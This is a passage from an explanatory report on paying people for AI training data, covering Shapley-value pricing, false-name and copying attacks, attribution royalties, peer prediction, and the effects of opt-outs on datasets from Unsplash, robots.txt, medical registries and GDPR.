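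None of this requires ownership, since a freelancer with a steady job also has something to lose. An owner who receives royalties could lose more if the contract let the buyer stop paying for years of earlier, honest work as well as refuse new work. This deterrent weakens as the right to royalties becomes more secure. If nobody could take the royalties away, a cheat would lose only future sales.

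Most people's stake would also be very small. Someone who expects to earn $2 a year from their posts won't be deterred by the risk of losing it. Free-riding in a large pool weakens the deterrent further, unless the pool can identify and expel cheats. People who are about to leave, or who have sold their data for a lump sum, have no future payments to protect. And a stake in royalties won't stop a hotel owner who stands to gain far more from extra bookings.

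The argument works best for established contributors with valuable data and a reputation under their real name. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which had €17 million for open-source software in 2024, contrasts with the tea project. Applicants answer 12 open questions about their project and its costs. The fund's technologists and outside experts assess the answers, which can take six months. The fund then pays the developers as they reach agreed milestones. An impostor could copy someone else's project in an application but would struggle to make the promised improvements.

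Swierzy and colleagues judge the fund to be fairly resistant to fraud, based on an analysis of possible attacks rather than a count of real ones. A project's history, they say, is especially hard to fake. An applicant can buy "stars", which are user endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, for as little as €0.08 each, but a convincing record of use takes years to build. They also reviewed 21 papers on open-source projects and found strong signs that funding improves the projects, with only one example of harm. Paying known people for agreed work seems to have very different results from paying strangers by formula.

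Six months of expert review makes sense for a library that thousands of companies use, but it would cost too much for a restaurant review. Markets for small contributions therefore have to rely on cheaper, automatic checks, which can be intrusive. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on some projects Outlier takes screenshots of contributors' screens about once a minute, and that a single suspicious one can delay their pay. The company also collects identity documents and facial measurements.

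In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about Outlier's data collection. Scale AI rejects the complaints and says its monitoring protects against fraud, and regulators have not found any wrongdoing. Contributors can refuse screen recording, but then they can't do paid work on the projects that require it. Some who refuse will be honest specialists who don't want a stranger to see their email, and a determined cheat who accepts recording can still read a chatbot's answer off a second device.

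## Can pay be tied to the quality of data?

Taking screenshots of contributors' screens may deter some cheats, but it gives honest people no reason to do better work. Pay that depends on quality would give them one, but the buyer needs a way to measure quality. Researchers have worked out three main kinds of payment rule, which base pay on how much a contributor's data improves a model, how much it influences what the model writes, or how well it fits with what other people supply.

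### Paying for what the data adds

The simplest way to price someone's data is to train a model with and without it, then pay for the difference in performance. But Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar point out in *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) that two sellers of identical data would each get nothing. If two sisters sold matching grocery records, for example, removing one sister's records would not make the model worse, because it would still have the other's.

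The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group earns, avoids this problem. If contributors joined one at a time, each could be credited with the value their data adds to the data already there. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining.

Suppose Ana and Ben sell speech recordings to a company that makes transcription software. Ana's recordings alone would be worth $60 to the company and Ben's alone $40. The two sets together would be worth only $80, because they overlap.

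| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | $60 | $20 |
| Ben, then Ana | $40 | $40 |
| Average (the payment) | $50 | $30 |

Suppose Ben checks his transcripts more carefully, which makes his recordings worth $10 more whether or not the company also has Ana's. He then adds $30 or $50, depending on the order, so his payment rises to $40. He receives the full $10 increase, whereas an equal-split dividend would have given him a tiny fraction of a cent of it.

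With n contributors, the Shapley value of contributor i is

φ_i = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [V(S with i) − V(S)].

The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, and s is the number of people in S. V(S) is how well a model trained on that group's data performs. The fraction in front is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

*Data Shapley* (2019), by Ghorbani and Zou, applied this formula to training data. The formula's appeal is mainly fairness. The payments add up to the total, people with interchangeable data get the same amount, and people whose data never helps get nothing. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these conditions and also pays each person the same for two tasks combined as it would for the two tasks separately.

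The calculation requires a model for every possible group. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, put the number at about a million for 20 pieces of data and 10^15 for 50. Sampling some of the joining orders takes less computation, but still a lot. For 50 sellers, Agarwal and colleagues' formula requires about 37,000 random orders per seller to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no share is off by more than five percentage points. That means nearly four million training runs, and the permitted error is still larger than the average seller's 2% share. This might be practical for a forecasting model that trains in a fraction of a second, but not for a language model. Jia and colleagues' proposed exchange would therefore rely on small models.

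The payments also depend on the test the buyer uses to measure performance. If the transcription company tests its software only on adults, recordings of children will earn nothing, however accurate they are. Contributors who learn what is on the test can tailor their data to it.

Agarwal and colleagues use the rule more narrowly, to divide money fairly among sellers. Their example is a group of shops selling foot-traffic records to a company that forecasts demand. They assume that the sellers can't improve their data, so their work doesn't test whether the rule makes anyone more careful.

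### When copying pays

Shapley values work for a fixed list of contributors, but people who sell data online can open extra accounts. Agarwal and colleagues imagine two owners of identical data that is worth $1 to the buyer. Whoever joins first adds $1 and the other adds nothing. Each is equally likely to be first, so each gets 50 cents. If one of them opens a second account and uploads a copy, the $1 is split equally among three accounts and that owner collects 67 cents, though the copy doesn't improve the model.

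Each further copy adds less than the one before. If the data is worth $1,000, the copier gets $500 with one account, $667 with two, $750 with three and $800 with four. If a false account costs $70, the price a seller first quoted to AlgorithmWatch, the copier would gain by buying a second and a third account but not a fourth.

One fix, from Agarwal and colleagues, is to reduce the pay for data that resembles other data on sale. They multiply each contributor's Shapley value by e^(−λ × similarity), where similarity is the sum of the scores (1 for an exact copy) comparing that contributor's data with everyone else's, and λ sets how harsh the penalty is. Another fix is the Banzhaf value, which averages what a contributor adds over every possible group of other contributors instead of every order in which contributors could join. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data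 Markets* (2020) includes it among several rules that resist copying.

| Rule | Each owner's pay if nobody copies | Copier's pay after one copy | Honest owner's pay after one copy | Total paid after one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50¢ | 67¢ | 33¢ | $1.00 |
| Shapley value with a similarity penalty (λ = 1) | 18¢ | 9¢ | 5¢ | 14¢ |
| Banzhaf value | 50¢ | 50¢ | 25¢ | 75¢ |

Both repairs make copying unprofitable, but the honest owner still loses money when the other one copies. The similarity penalty is especially hard on honest owners, because even when neither copies, it pays the two of them a total of only 37 cents for data worth $1. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the full value of the data and make copying unprofitable. The penalty does help quality in one way, by giving people a reason to supply data that nobody else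 is selling.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, would instead group near-copies and calculate one payment for each group. In their tests on artificial data, a cheat who uploaded copies under false names earned 1.74 times the honest amount under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times with grouping. The buyer has to decide how similar two items must be to count as copies, and Burnat and Davidson found that a threshold that suits images can be wrong for text. A threshold that is too loose merges honest people's similar work, and one that is too strict misses paraphrases.

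Grouping also does not settle how to divide a group's payment when two people really own the same data. Splitting it equally between accounts would again give the copier 67 cents.

Owners can also profit from false names without copying any data. Suppose a company pays $1 for a set of translations and needs both the French half and the English half, which have different owners. Each owner gets 50 cents. If the owner of the French half splits it between two accounts, and the company needs both parts, each of the three accounts gets a third and that owner collects 67 cents. Software that looks for similar items won't detect this. The buyer has to find out that one person controls both accounts, for example by checking identities. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can pay every account its exact Shapley value and also stop owners from profiting by using false names.

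Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this kind of splitting a "shell company attack". They propose calculating a Shapley value for each item and paying each account the total for its items, so that splitting items across accounts doesn't change what their owner earns. This doesn't stop people from adding copies, so a buyer would need to combine it with grouping. Although Lee and colleagues found a much faster way to estimate the totals, the number of training runs still grows at least in proportion to the number of items. A collection of a million photographs would need something like a million runs.

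Zahn and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach that judges data partly by its source. They score each item on how well it agrees with other data, whether anyone has verified it, the contributor's record, and how recent it is. In tests on five small datasets, a model trained on the best 20% of the data had 47% less error than one trained on all of it, weighted equally. But when the scores for verification and the contributor's record were random noise, multiplying all four scores together gave results up to 85% worse than ignoring the source.

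Source-based pay would also be unfair to newcomers. In Zahn and colleagues' scheme, an unverified item from a new contributor might score 0.25 for verification and 0.4 for reputation, while a peer-reviewed item from an established contributor might score 0.85 and 0.8. Multiplying each pair gives 0.10 and 0.68, so the newcomer would earn about a seventh as much for equally good data.

### Royalties for influence

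Many authors and musicians want AI companies to pay them whenever a model draws on their work, much as a radio station pays for each song it plays. Such payments depend on data attribution, which means estimating how much each piece of training data influenced a model or one of its outputs.

The main methods for tracing a model's output to its training data use gradients. During training, each example pushes the model's millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, up or down a little so that the model predicts the example better. The gradient describes these pushes. TRAK, a widely used attribution method, compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of text the model has written. If both push the parameters in similar directions, TRAK treats the example as an influence on the output. This takes far less computation than retraining the model without each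 author's work.

A toy model with only two parameters shows the idea. Suppose the model writes a sentence about a space battle, whose pushes are 2 and 1. A line from the *Star Wars* screenplay has pushes of 4 and 2, and a line from *Romeo and Juliet* has pushes of 1 and −1. To compare them, multiply the matching pushes and add the results:

- *Star Wars*: (2 × 4) + (1 × 2) = 10
- *Romeo and Juliet*: (2 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 1

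The royalty would go to the owner of *Star Wars*. But the pushes get smaller as the model gets better at predicting a text, because there is less to correct. If the model predicts the screenplay almost perfectly and the pushes shrink to 0.4 and 0.2, the screenplay's score drops to 1. If the developer also makes the model worse at predicting *Romeo and Juliet*, so that its pushes grow to 10 and −10, the play's score rises to 10. The royalty is then assigned to the play, which is out of copyright, so the developer pays nothing even though the model still writes about space battles.

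*FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dartmouth College, tested whether a developer could do this. The researchers trained a small language model on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They treated 15 of the books as earning royalties for their authors and the other five as free. For each piece of text the model wrote, they split the royalty equally among the 1,000 training examples with the highest attribution scores. If 720 of these examples came from the 15 books, their authors got 72 cents of each dollar.

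The team then trained one version of the model further on the authors' books. In the other versions, they also made the model "unlearn" the free books, which means adjusting it to predict them less well. They measured the authors' share using TRAK and a related method, LoGra, averaging over five ways of choosing the free books.

| Further training | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra | Next-token accuracy on the authors' books |
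|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72¢ | 72¢ | 0.681 |
| Authors' books only | 65¢ (down 9.1%) | 67¢ (down 6.9%) | 0.605 |
| Authors' books, with mild unlearning of free books | 47¢ (down 35.8%) | 61¢ (down 15.3%) | 0.580 |
| Authors' books, with stronger unlearning of free books | 26¢ (down 62.5%) | 60¢ (down 16.7%) | 0.484 |

With the strongest version, the worst-affected author lost 88.6% of their pay under TRAK. The developer didn't need to break the rules, tamper with the data or even know which attribution method the payments would use.

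The model still imitated the authors. Another AI system guessed which book each passage of the model's output most resembled, and was right 67% of the time before the extra training and 82% after the strongest version. But the model became much worse at predicting passages it hadn't seen from the authors' books, as the last column shows. Keating and colleagues suspect that it was memorising the books it had trained on. A company with paying customers might not accept this loss of accuracy to save on royalties.

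The model was also tiny, with about 11 million parameters, and other attribution methods may be harder to manipulate. I put more weight on the smaller cuts of 9.1% and 6.9%, because developers often give a model extra training on good writing, and a company could explain that more easily than making its model forget Shakespeare.

Even an attribution method that nobody could manipulate would measure influence rather than quality. If a model repeats a wrong dose from a careless medical post, the post's writer earns a royalty. Contributors can also exploit attribution methods. Keating and colleagues cite research in which examples that a model predicts badly earned more, so a writer might earn more for strange text than for accurate text.

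Even so, Keating and colleagues list two music-rights organisations, STIM and SOCAN, among those calling for such royalties. STIM launched an AI licence for music in September 2025, and SOCAN announced a partnership with an attribution company in July 2026.

Codatta, a data platform, has tried promising royalties for photographs of food. *MM-Food-100K* (Dong, Muraoka and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 87,000 people supplied 1.2 million acceptable photographs in six weeks without payment up front. Codatta released 100,000 of these for research and kept the rest to sell. It plans to share the revenue according to each contribution's quality and how much buyers use it, but the royalties were still only a promise when the paper appeared in August 2025.

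Training on the photographs reduced one model's average error in estimating calories from 126.5 to 104.2, though a stronger model improved only from 98.7 to 95.8. But Dong and colleagues, who work for organisations behind the project, had no comparison group on a flat fee, so it is unclear whether the royalties made anyone more careful. AI systems checked every photograph, and people could correct and resubmit the ones that failed. This checking may explain the photographs' quality just as well. The royalties may also turn out to be small. If the contributors eventually shared $1 million, the average photograph would earn 83 cents.

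### Paying people who agree

Peer prediction is meant for labels that a buyer can't check against right answers, so it compares them with other contributors' labels. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005, and later researchers adapted it for people who each answer many similar questions.

Suppose raters label online comments as safe or unsafe. Of these comments, 80% are safe, and a rater who reads a comment judges it correctly 90% of the time. The buyer could pay two raters whenever they agree. Honest raters would agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. But two raters who always say "safe" without reading would agree 100% of the time and earn more.

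The solution is to take how often the raters agree on the same comment and subtract how often they agree on *different* comments. If one rater's answer about comment 12 matches the other's answer about comment 57, the match can't come from reading the same comment. Two raters who always say "safe" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

Honest raters score higher. Each says "safe" about 74% of the comments (90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones). Two honest raters judging different comments therefore give the same answer 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the time. They agree 82% of the time on the same comment, so their score is 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205.

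A rater who reads only half of the comments and calls the rest "safe" scores half as much, about 0.10, when paired with an honest rater, so the rule rewards extra reading. If reading a comment properly takes 5 cents' worth of effort, the buyer has to pay about 25 cents per point to make it worthwhile. The buyer also needs many comments, because chance typically moves a rater's average score by about 0.2 over ten comments and about 0.06 over a hundred.

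This works only if the other raters are honest. Someone whose peers always say "safe" will score zero whatever they do, so reading the comments would be a waste of effort.

### When raters use the same chatbot

Chatbots create a more serious problem, because they let lazy raters agree on the same comment without always giving the same answer. Suppose two raters paste in the answers of one chatbot, which is also right 90% of the time. Their answers to the same comment always match, but their answers to different comments match only 61.5% of the time, so they score 1 − 0.615 = 0.385, nearly twice what honest readers get. They would score just as well if the chatbot's answers were completely wrong, as long as it said "safe" equally often.

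*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) proposes a way to score raters when some of them paste in a chatbot's answers. The buyer has a chatbot label the same comments, groups them by its label, and compares raters only within each group. In the group the chatbot labeled safe, raters who paste its answers say "safe" every time. They agree just as often on different comments as on the same one, so they score zero. Honest raters still earn something, because they agree about some of the chatbot's mistakes.

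| What both raters do | Score for simple agreement | Score after subtracting agreement on different comments | Score within the chatbot's piles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "safe" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Read every comment | 0.82 | 0.205 | 0.096 |
| Paste the same chatbot's answers | 1 | 0.385 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the buyer's chatbot gives exactly the same answers as the raters' chatbot, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the raters' own. Honest raters' scores also fall by more than half in that column, so the buyer would have to pay about 52 cents per point, instead of 25, to make reading worthwhile. As with paying people to check an AI's answers, rewarding honest work becomes more expensive as the AI improves.

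Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels for offensive comments and on people's preferences between AI answers. They replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats, who copied a chatbot, answered at random or usually gave the most common answer. On the preference data, a randomly chosen real rater outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% under the older rule. The improvement was much smaller for offensive comments, for example from 92% to 94% on one set of labels.

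The method worked reliably only when the buyer used the same AI model as the cheats. A buyer who doesn't know which model the cheats used can try several and take each rater's lowest score. But even two sets of answers from the same model differed enough that cheats kept some of their advantage, so the researchers' strongest guarantee doesn't hold in practice. A rater who reads a comment and blends their own opinion with the chatbot's might still get around the method.

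Nobody in this study earned money according to their score, so it shows that the method can detect cheats, but not that it makes people more careful. The study also used old models, such as GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues warn that if AI becomes much better than people at a task, the method could reward people for sharing the same mistakes.

### Comparing whole datasets

A hospital or shop that sells thousands of records at once can add fake ones to earn more. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a payment rule for this situation, based on a standard statistical test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same source.

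Suppose several companies sell recordings of customer phone calls. To score one company, the buyer would

1. choose a feature that turns each recording into a number, such as its length;
2. pick one call at random from the other companies' recordings, say one that lasts four minutes;
3. work out what share of the company's calls last four minutes or less, and the same share for the other companies; and
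4. square the difference between the two shares to get a penalty.

If the share is 60% for the other companies and 58% for an honest company, the honest company's penalty is 0.02² = 0.0004. If a cheating company adds long fake calls that lower its share to 30%, its penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. The buyer repeats this for many features and pays more to companies with a lower average penalty.

An honest company also benefits from supplying more data, because a small sample can look odd by chance. If the other companies have 10,000 calls in total, the expected penalty in the basic version is at most about 0.0017 for an honest company with 100 calls, and about 0.0002 for one with 1,000. Inventing 900 calls that resemble the first 100 wouldn't have the same effect, because the fakes would repeat whatever was odd about the originals.

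In the basic version, the buyer must state in advance how likely different patterns of data are, then use the company's records to make the best possible prediction of everyone else's. Clinton and colleagues prove that honesty gives the lowest expected penalty if everyone else is honest. They also offer a simpler version, close to the four steps above, in which the buyer doesn't have to state these likelihoods. A company can still gain a little by cheating in this version, but the possible gain shrinks as the amount of data grows.

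In tests of the simpler version with fakes made by small AI models, adding 2,500 invented sentences to 2,500 real ones raised the penalty from 0.00003 to 0.0005. Adding 1,000 fake flower photographs to 1,000 real ones raised it from 0.0002 to 0.0032. Standard statistical tests also detected these fakes, but in simulations with simpler data, each test rewarded at least one kind of fabrication that the new rule penalised.

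The proof assumes that all the honest data comes from the same source, which could be a serious problem for coverage. Suppose one company serves mostly elderly customers, who talk for longer, so only 10% of its calls last four minutes or less. Its penalty is 0.5² = 0.25, far higher than the cheat's 0.09, even though its recordings are real and may be just what the buyer lacks. The choice of features also matters, because if the buyer checks only the length of calls, invented conversations of the right length will pass.

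### Which rule for which data?

Shapley values are most practical when there are only a few known sellers with large datasets and the buyer can test the task well, as with forecasting sales. They could divide money between two data unions, but probably not among a union's million members. Attribution suits books and songs better, where the alternative is often a flat fee that doesn't depend on how much a model uses each work. It could divide a fixed sum among authors, but it gives them little reason to check their facts.

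Peer prediction suits short, commissioned judgments that at least two people can make about the same item. It needs questions on which honest people tend to agree. Suppose raters choose the poem they prefer from each pair, the better-liked poem is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and 60% of readers prefer it. Two honest raters would agree on 52% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance, so they would score only 0.02. The buyer would need about 5,000 pairs to tell an honest rater from one who flips a coin. Clinton and colleagues' rule is best for organisations that collect the same kind of data from similar people, such as hospitals sharing routine scans.

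These rules are of little use for clicks, because one person's clicks are worth too little to price. They also all work poorly when a true answer is rare. Suppose a comment in the earlier example recommends a wild mushroom. An expert knows the mushroom is poisonous but expects the other raters to call the comment safe. If she says "unsafe", she won't match them on that comment, and she will match them on 26% of other comments, so her score is 0 − 0.26 = −0.26. If she lies and says "safe", she scores 1 − 0.74 = +0.26. Telling the truth therefore earns her 0.52 points less, or 13 cents less at 25 cents a point.

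A Shapley payment would reward her only if the buyer's test included poisonous mushrooms. Attribution might pay her well, because models predict unusual statements poorly, but it would pay just as well for an unusual falsehood. Clinton and colleagues' rule would treat a dataset full of rare cases as suspicious.

The buyer could offset this by paying a specialist to check some of the disagreements. If the specialist checks one in ten, a bonus of more than $1.30 for a correct minority answer would make honesty worthwhile for the mushroom expert. Checking is affordable when one specialist can settle the question in a minute, but it is much harder when specialists disagree or when only the seller knows the answer.

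## What happens to the data when people can withhold it?

Payment rules only matter for data that people agree to supply. A right to refuse changes who is in a dataset and can also change the behavior of those who stay. One of these effects can improve the data while the other makes it worse.

Suppose 100 patients keep diaries of their missed doses, and a company uses the diaries to train a system that predicts missed doses. Seventy of the patients miss one dose a month and 30 miss ten, so the true average is 3.7. If everyone has to take part, and the 30 who miss ten report only half of theirs out of embarrassment, the diaries will show an average of 2.2.

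Now suppose the patients can refuse. If 20 of the forgetful ones leave and the other ten feel safe enough to tell the truth, every remaining diary is accurate, but the average is 2.1, slightly further from the truth than before. If only five leave and the other 25 tell the truth, the average is 3.4, which is much closer. In the first case, the company could bring the average back to 3.7 by counting each of the remaining ten forgetful patients three times, but only if it knew who had left and the ten who stayed resembled them.

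### Photographers who left Unsplash

Unsplash is a large website where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. In the summer of 2020, it released 25,000 of them as a dataset for training AI, including commercial systems. Photographers couldn't opt out, so those who objected could only delete their work or stop uploading.

In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024, retitled *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* in 2025), Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues treated the release as a natural experiment, comparing photographers who had pictures in the dataset with photographers who didn't. The two groups had behaved alike before the release, so the release probably caused any gap that opened afterwards.

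Photographers in the dataset left Unsplash more often, though the difference in the paper's own table is slight. The change was larger among those who stayed. They uploaded about 40% fewer new pictures than the comparison group. Professionals and people with many pictures in the dataset reacted most. The gap widened after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion reached the public, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from the Spanish business school Esade, where one of the researchers works. The photographers didn't post more on Instagram, so they don't seem to have just moved their pictures there.

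Peukert and colleagues also calculated how much the supply of new pictures would have fallen if Unsplash had put everyone's work in the dataset. They write in the paper's introduction that it would have halved, but their calculation gives a fall of 39%.

The remaining uploads were also less useful for training. Across all users, they became about 5% less varied and 30% less novel. In later estimates from Esade, variety fell by about 4% over three years and repetition rose by 2.5%. The 30% fall in novelty and the 2.5% rise in repetition may describe much the same change. For example, if new pictures were on average 92% similar to older ones, a 2.5% rise would make them 94.3% similar, and the part that was new would shrink from 8% to 5.7%, a fall of almost 30%.

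Most of this loss came from a change in who was uploading, rather than from individual photographers taking duller pictures. The lost coverage would therefore be hard to restore by asking the remaining photographers to try harder.

The study is good evidence that using people's work without their consent can lower the quality of what they supply next, but much weaker evidence that ownership would restore it. The photographers in the study had no right to refuse AI training for pictures on the free site, and they got no share of the proceeds from the dataset. Nobody asked them why they had cut back. They might have resented the lack of consent, or they might have seen no point in helping to train a competitor, in which case they would have refused permission if asked.

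Unsplash promises to keep pictures on its paid service, Unsplash+, out of AI training. Photographers in the dataset were three times as likely to join it, evidently because they wanted money, protection or both. But the pictures they put there are still missing from AI training data. A right to refuse might therefore have helped Unsplash by keeping professionals active on the site, without helping the companies that wanted to train on their work.

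### Websites that turn crawlers away

Website owners can refuse to let AI developers collect their pages without taking those pages offline. They publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they don't want. A crawler can ignore the file, but the EU requires developers of general-purpose AI models to respect machine-readable refusals.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training datasets. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these datasets came from sites that completely blocked the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it had risen from under 3% to 20–33%, and for news sites in that group it was nearly 45%.

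Longpre and colleagues predicted that developers who respected these refusals would have older and less varied data, with less text from news sites and forums and more from shops and company websites.

More recent figures show that refusal is still rare on the web as a whole. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures don't show that refusal has declined since 2024, because they are shares of sites rather than of text. Longpre and colleagues had also found restrictions on only 3.4% of randomly chosen sites, compared with 26.5% of the 2,000 largest sources. The true rates are probably a little higher than Lawenda's, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl,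 a public archive of web pages, and leave out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak registry of domain names, which doesn't leave out those sites, the rate was 4.30%.

Many of the opt-outs were chosen by website platforms and hosting companies rather than the site's owner. Lawenda traced between 15% and 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country, to these companies' default settings. A default opt-out reaches 60–95% of a company's sites, compared with at most 2.1% when owners have to switch it on.

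Website owners who choose for themselves which crawlers to block can make mistakes. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites blocked crawler names that Anthropic doesn't recognise but didn't block its real crawler. So even if the law gives people a right to withhold data, how much they withhold may depend largely on whoever sets the default.

The sites that block AI crawlers are often the ones a developer would most like to keep. Lawenda cites research in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. At those rates, if a developer started with 100 reputable news sites and 20 misinformation sites and dropped every site that blocks any AI crawler, about 40 reputable sites and 18 misinformation sites would remain. The misinformation share would rise from 17% to 31%. Filtering out the misinformation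 wouldn't bring back the 60 reputable sites.

### How much does a model lose?

The one direct measurement of this loss is fairly reassuring, although these figures make it sound severe. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained two small language models on a collection of educational web pages, one with and one without the sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. Excluding those sites removed 8% of the text. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.5 with the blocked sites and 42.8 without them.

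The small gain comes from a single test. Without that test, it would be a loss of 0.3 points, but there is almost no difference either way. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the text, the average barely changed.

One reason is that web pages get copied. Text matching New York Times articles was still about three-quarters as common as before after the newspaper's own site was removed from the data, largely because other sites had republished it. The same overlap problem arises in the sale of personal data. If someone else supplies the same data, a single owner's refusal has little effect on the developer and doesn't benefit the owner much.

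The losses appeared where copies of the blocked material are presumably scarcer. The model trained without the blocked sites did worse on facts that come from tables and lists, and was easier to fool with false claims written to mislead it. Fan and colleagues also gave more training to a model trained only on permitted text, with or without pages from medical sites that block crawlers. The medical pages made a noticeable difference to what the model knew.

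I don't think this refutes Longpre and colleagues. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might have made more use of the missing pages. The experiment also removed old pages from an existing collection, so it couldn't measure the effect of losing access to new reporting. But it does suggest that the damage from refusal is concentrated in specialist subjects.

How withholding affects a dataset's age depends on what developers do with copies they already have. Common Crawl respects a refusal when its crawler visits, but keeps pages it collected earlier. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset of images and captions taken from Common Crawl and found 353,000 robots.txt files that now name Common Crawl's crawler. The paper suggests that the owners changed their minds after Common Crawl had copied their pages. A developer who still uses the old copies gets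 a newspaper's 2019 articles but not its 2026 ones, which makes the dataset older.

The developers of Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, did the opposite. According to *Apertus* (2025), they removed a site's pages from every year of their collection if the site now blocks any AI crawler on their list, and English lost more text than the other languages. This respects the owners' current wishes more fully, but it also loses the old articles.

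### Patients missing from the records

Medical researchers have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers, because they often need patients' consent to use their records. In *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (2004), Jack Tu and colleagues describe a stroke register that could enrol only about half of eligible patients, even after the hospitals had improved their procedures. Of the patients who enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't enrol.

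If exactly half had enrolled, the true death rate would have been about 14%, twice what the register showed. A system trained on the register would have greatly underestimated how dangerous strokes are, even though each record was correct.

Some of the missing patients never refused, because they had died or gone home before anyone could ask them. An opt-out rule, which includes people unless they object, would have kept them in the data. The choice between opt-in and opt-out can therefore affect coverage more than how many people mind being included, much as it does for Czech websites.

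The bias isn't always this large, and its direction varies. In 2009, Michelle Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of consent to the use of medical records. About two-thirds of patients agreed, but the rate ranged from 37% to 93% across studies. People who agreed often differed from people who didn't in age, sex, income or health, but the direction varied from study to study. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to find out what is missing from each dataset. That usually requires at least some basic facts about the people who said no, and those people may not want to share them.

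### When refusal replaces disguise

Refusal can also make the remaining data cleaner. The best evidence is about clicks and comes from the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and led many websites to ask for consent before tracking visitors. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz used records from a company that tracks visitors across many travel websites to compare sites subject to the law with similar sites elsewhere, before and after it took effect.

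The company saw about 12.5% fewer consumers on the sites covered by the law. It could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and the researchers' measure of how often the same person reappeared in later weeks rose by about 8%. Advertisers also valued these consumers more highly on average, which offset part of the loss. The company's predictions of who would buy something didn't get significantly worse.

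The researchers attribute this to people who were already avoiding tracking before the law. A website recognises a returning visitor by a cookie, a small file it stores in the person's browser. Someone who disliked tracking could delete their cookies after every visit, and the website would count each visit as a new person.

For example, if ten travellers each visit a booking site four times and buy a ticket on the fourth visit, and two of them delete their cookies after every visit, the site's log will contain eight complete records and eight fragments. The site will appear to have had 16 visitors, half of whom came only once. Two of the fragments will show somebody buying a ticket on what looks like a first visit.

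If the two cautious travellers can click "no" instead, their fragments disappear from the log. The site loses a fifth of its travellers and half of its records, and every record it keeps is a complete history. A model trained on this log would learn much more accurately how people come to buy tickets. Because one person can account for several cookies, 12.5% fewer cookies needn't mean that 12.5% of people opted out.

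This evidence supports a modest version of the argument from trust, because people who can refuse openly have less reason to mislead. That explanation fits the evidence but isn't proven, since the company couldn't observe the people who had left. Frequent travellers might have been more willing to click "yes", which would also make the average visitor easier to follow. Visitors who are easy to track also aren't necessarily typical. If cautious people book later or choose different hotels, the model will be wrong about them.

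People will openly refuse to share their data, rather than disguise it, only if refusing is easy and they can still use the service. A traveller who has to accept tracking to see the fares will probably go back to deleting cookies. Photographers on Unsplash's free site had no similar workaround. They could keep new pictures out of later datasets only by not uploading them there or, once Unsplash+ existed, by moving to that paid service.

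### Paying people not to leave

Payment could persuade people to keep supplying data they would otherwise withhold. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models this on a platform that sells people's work alongside AI imitations of it. In the model, payment keeps the creators and their data on the platform, but it also leads the platform to stop protecting the creators' sales.

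Two photographers, Hugo and Lea, sell pictures through a website that also sells images from an AI system trained on their work. The site charges one price for all photographs and another for AI images, and pays each photographer 30% of their own sales. Staying on the site costs the photographers something, and a photographer who leaves takes their training data with them.

Customers' tastes are spread evenly between Hugo's style and Lea's. The values come from one of Luo and colleagues' illustrations, scaled up to 1,000 customers and prices in dollars. A picture by Hugo is worth $7 to someone whose taste it fits perfectly, and one by Lea is worth $4. Each is worth less to customers whose taste it fits less well. The AI's images are halfway between the two in quality, but the AI can match anyone's taste, so its images are worth $5.50 to every customer. The website charges $5.50 in all versions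 of the example.

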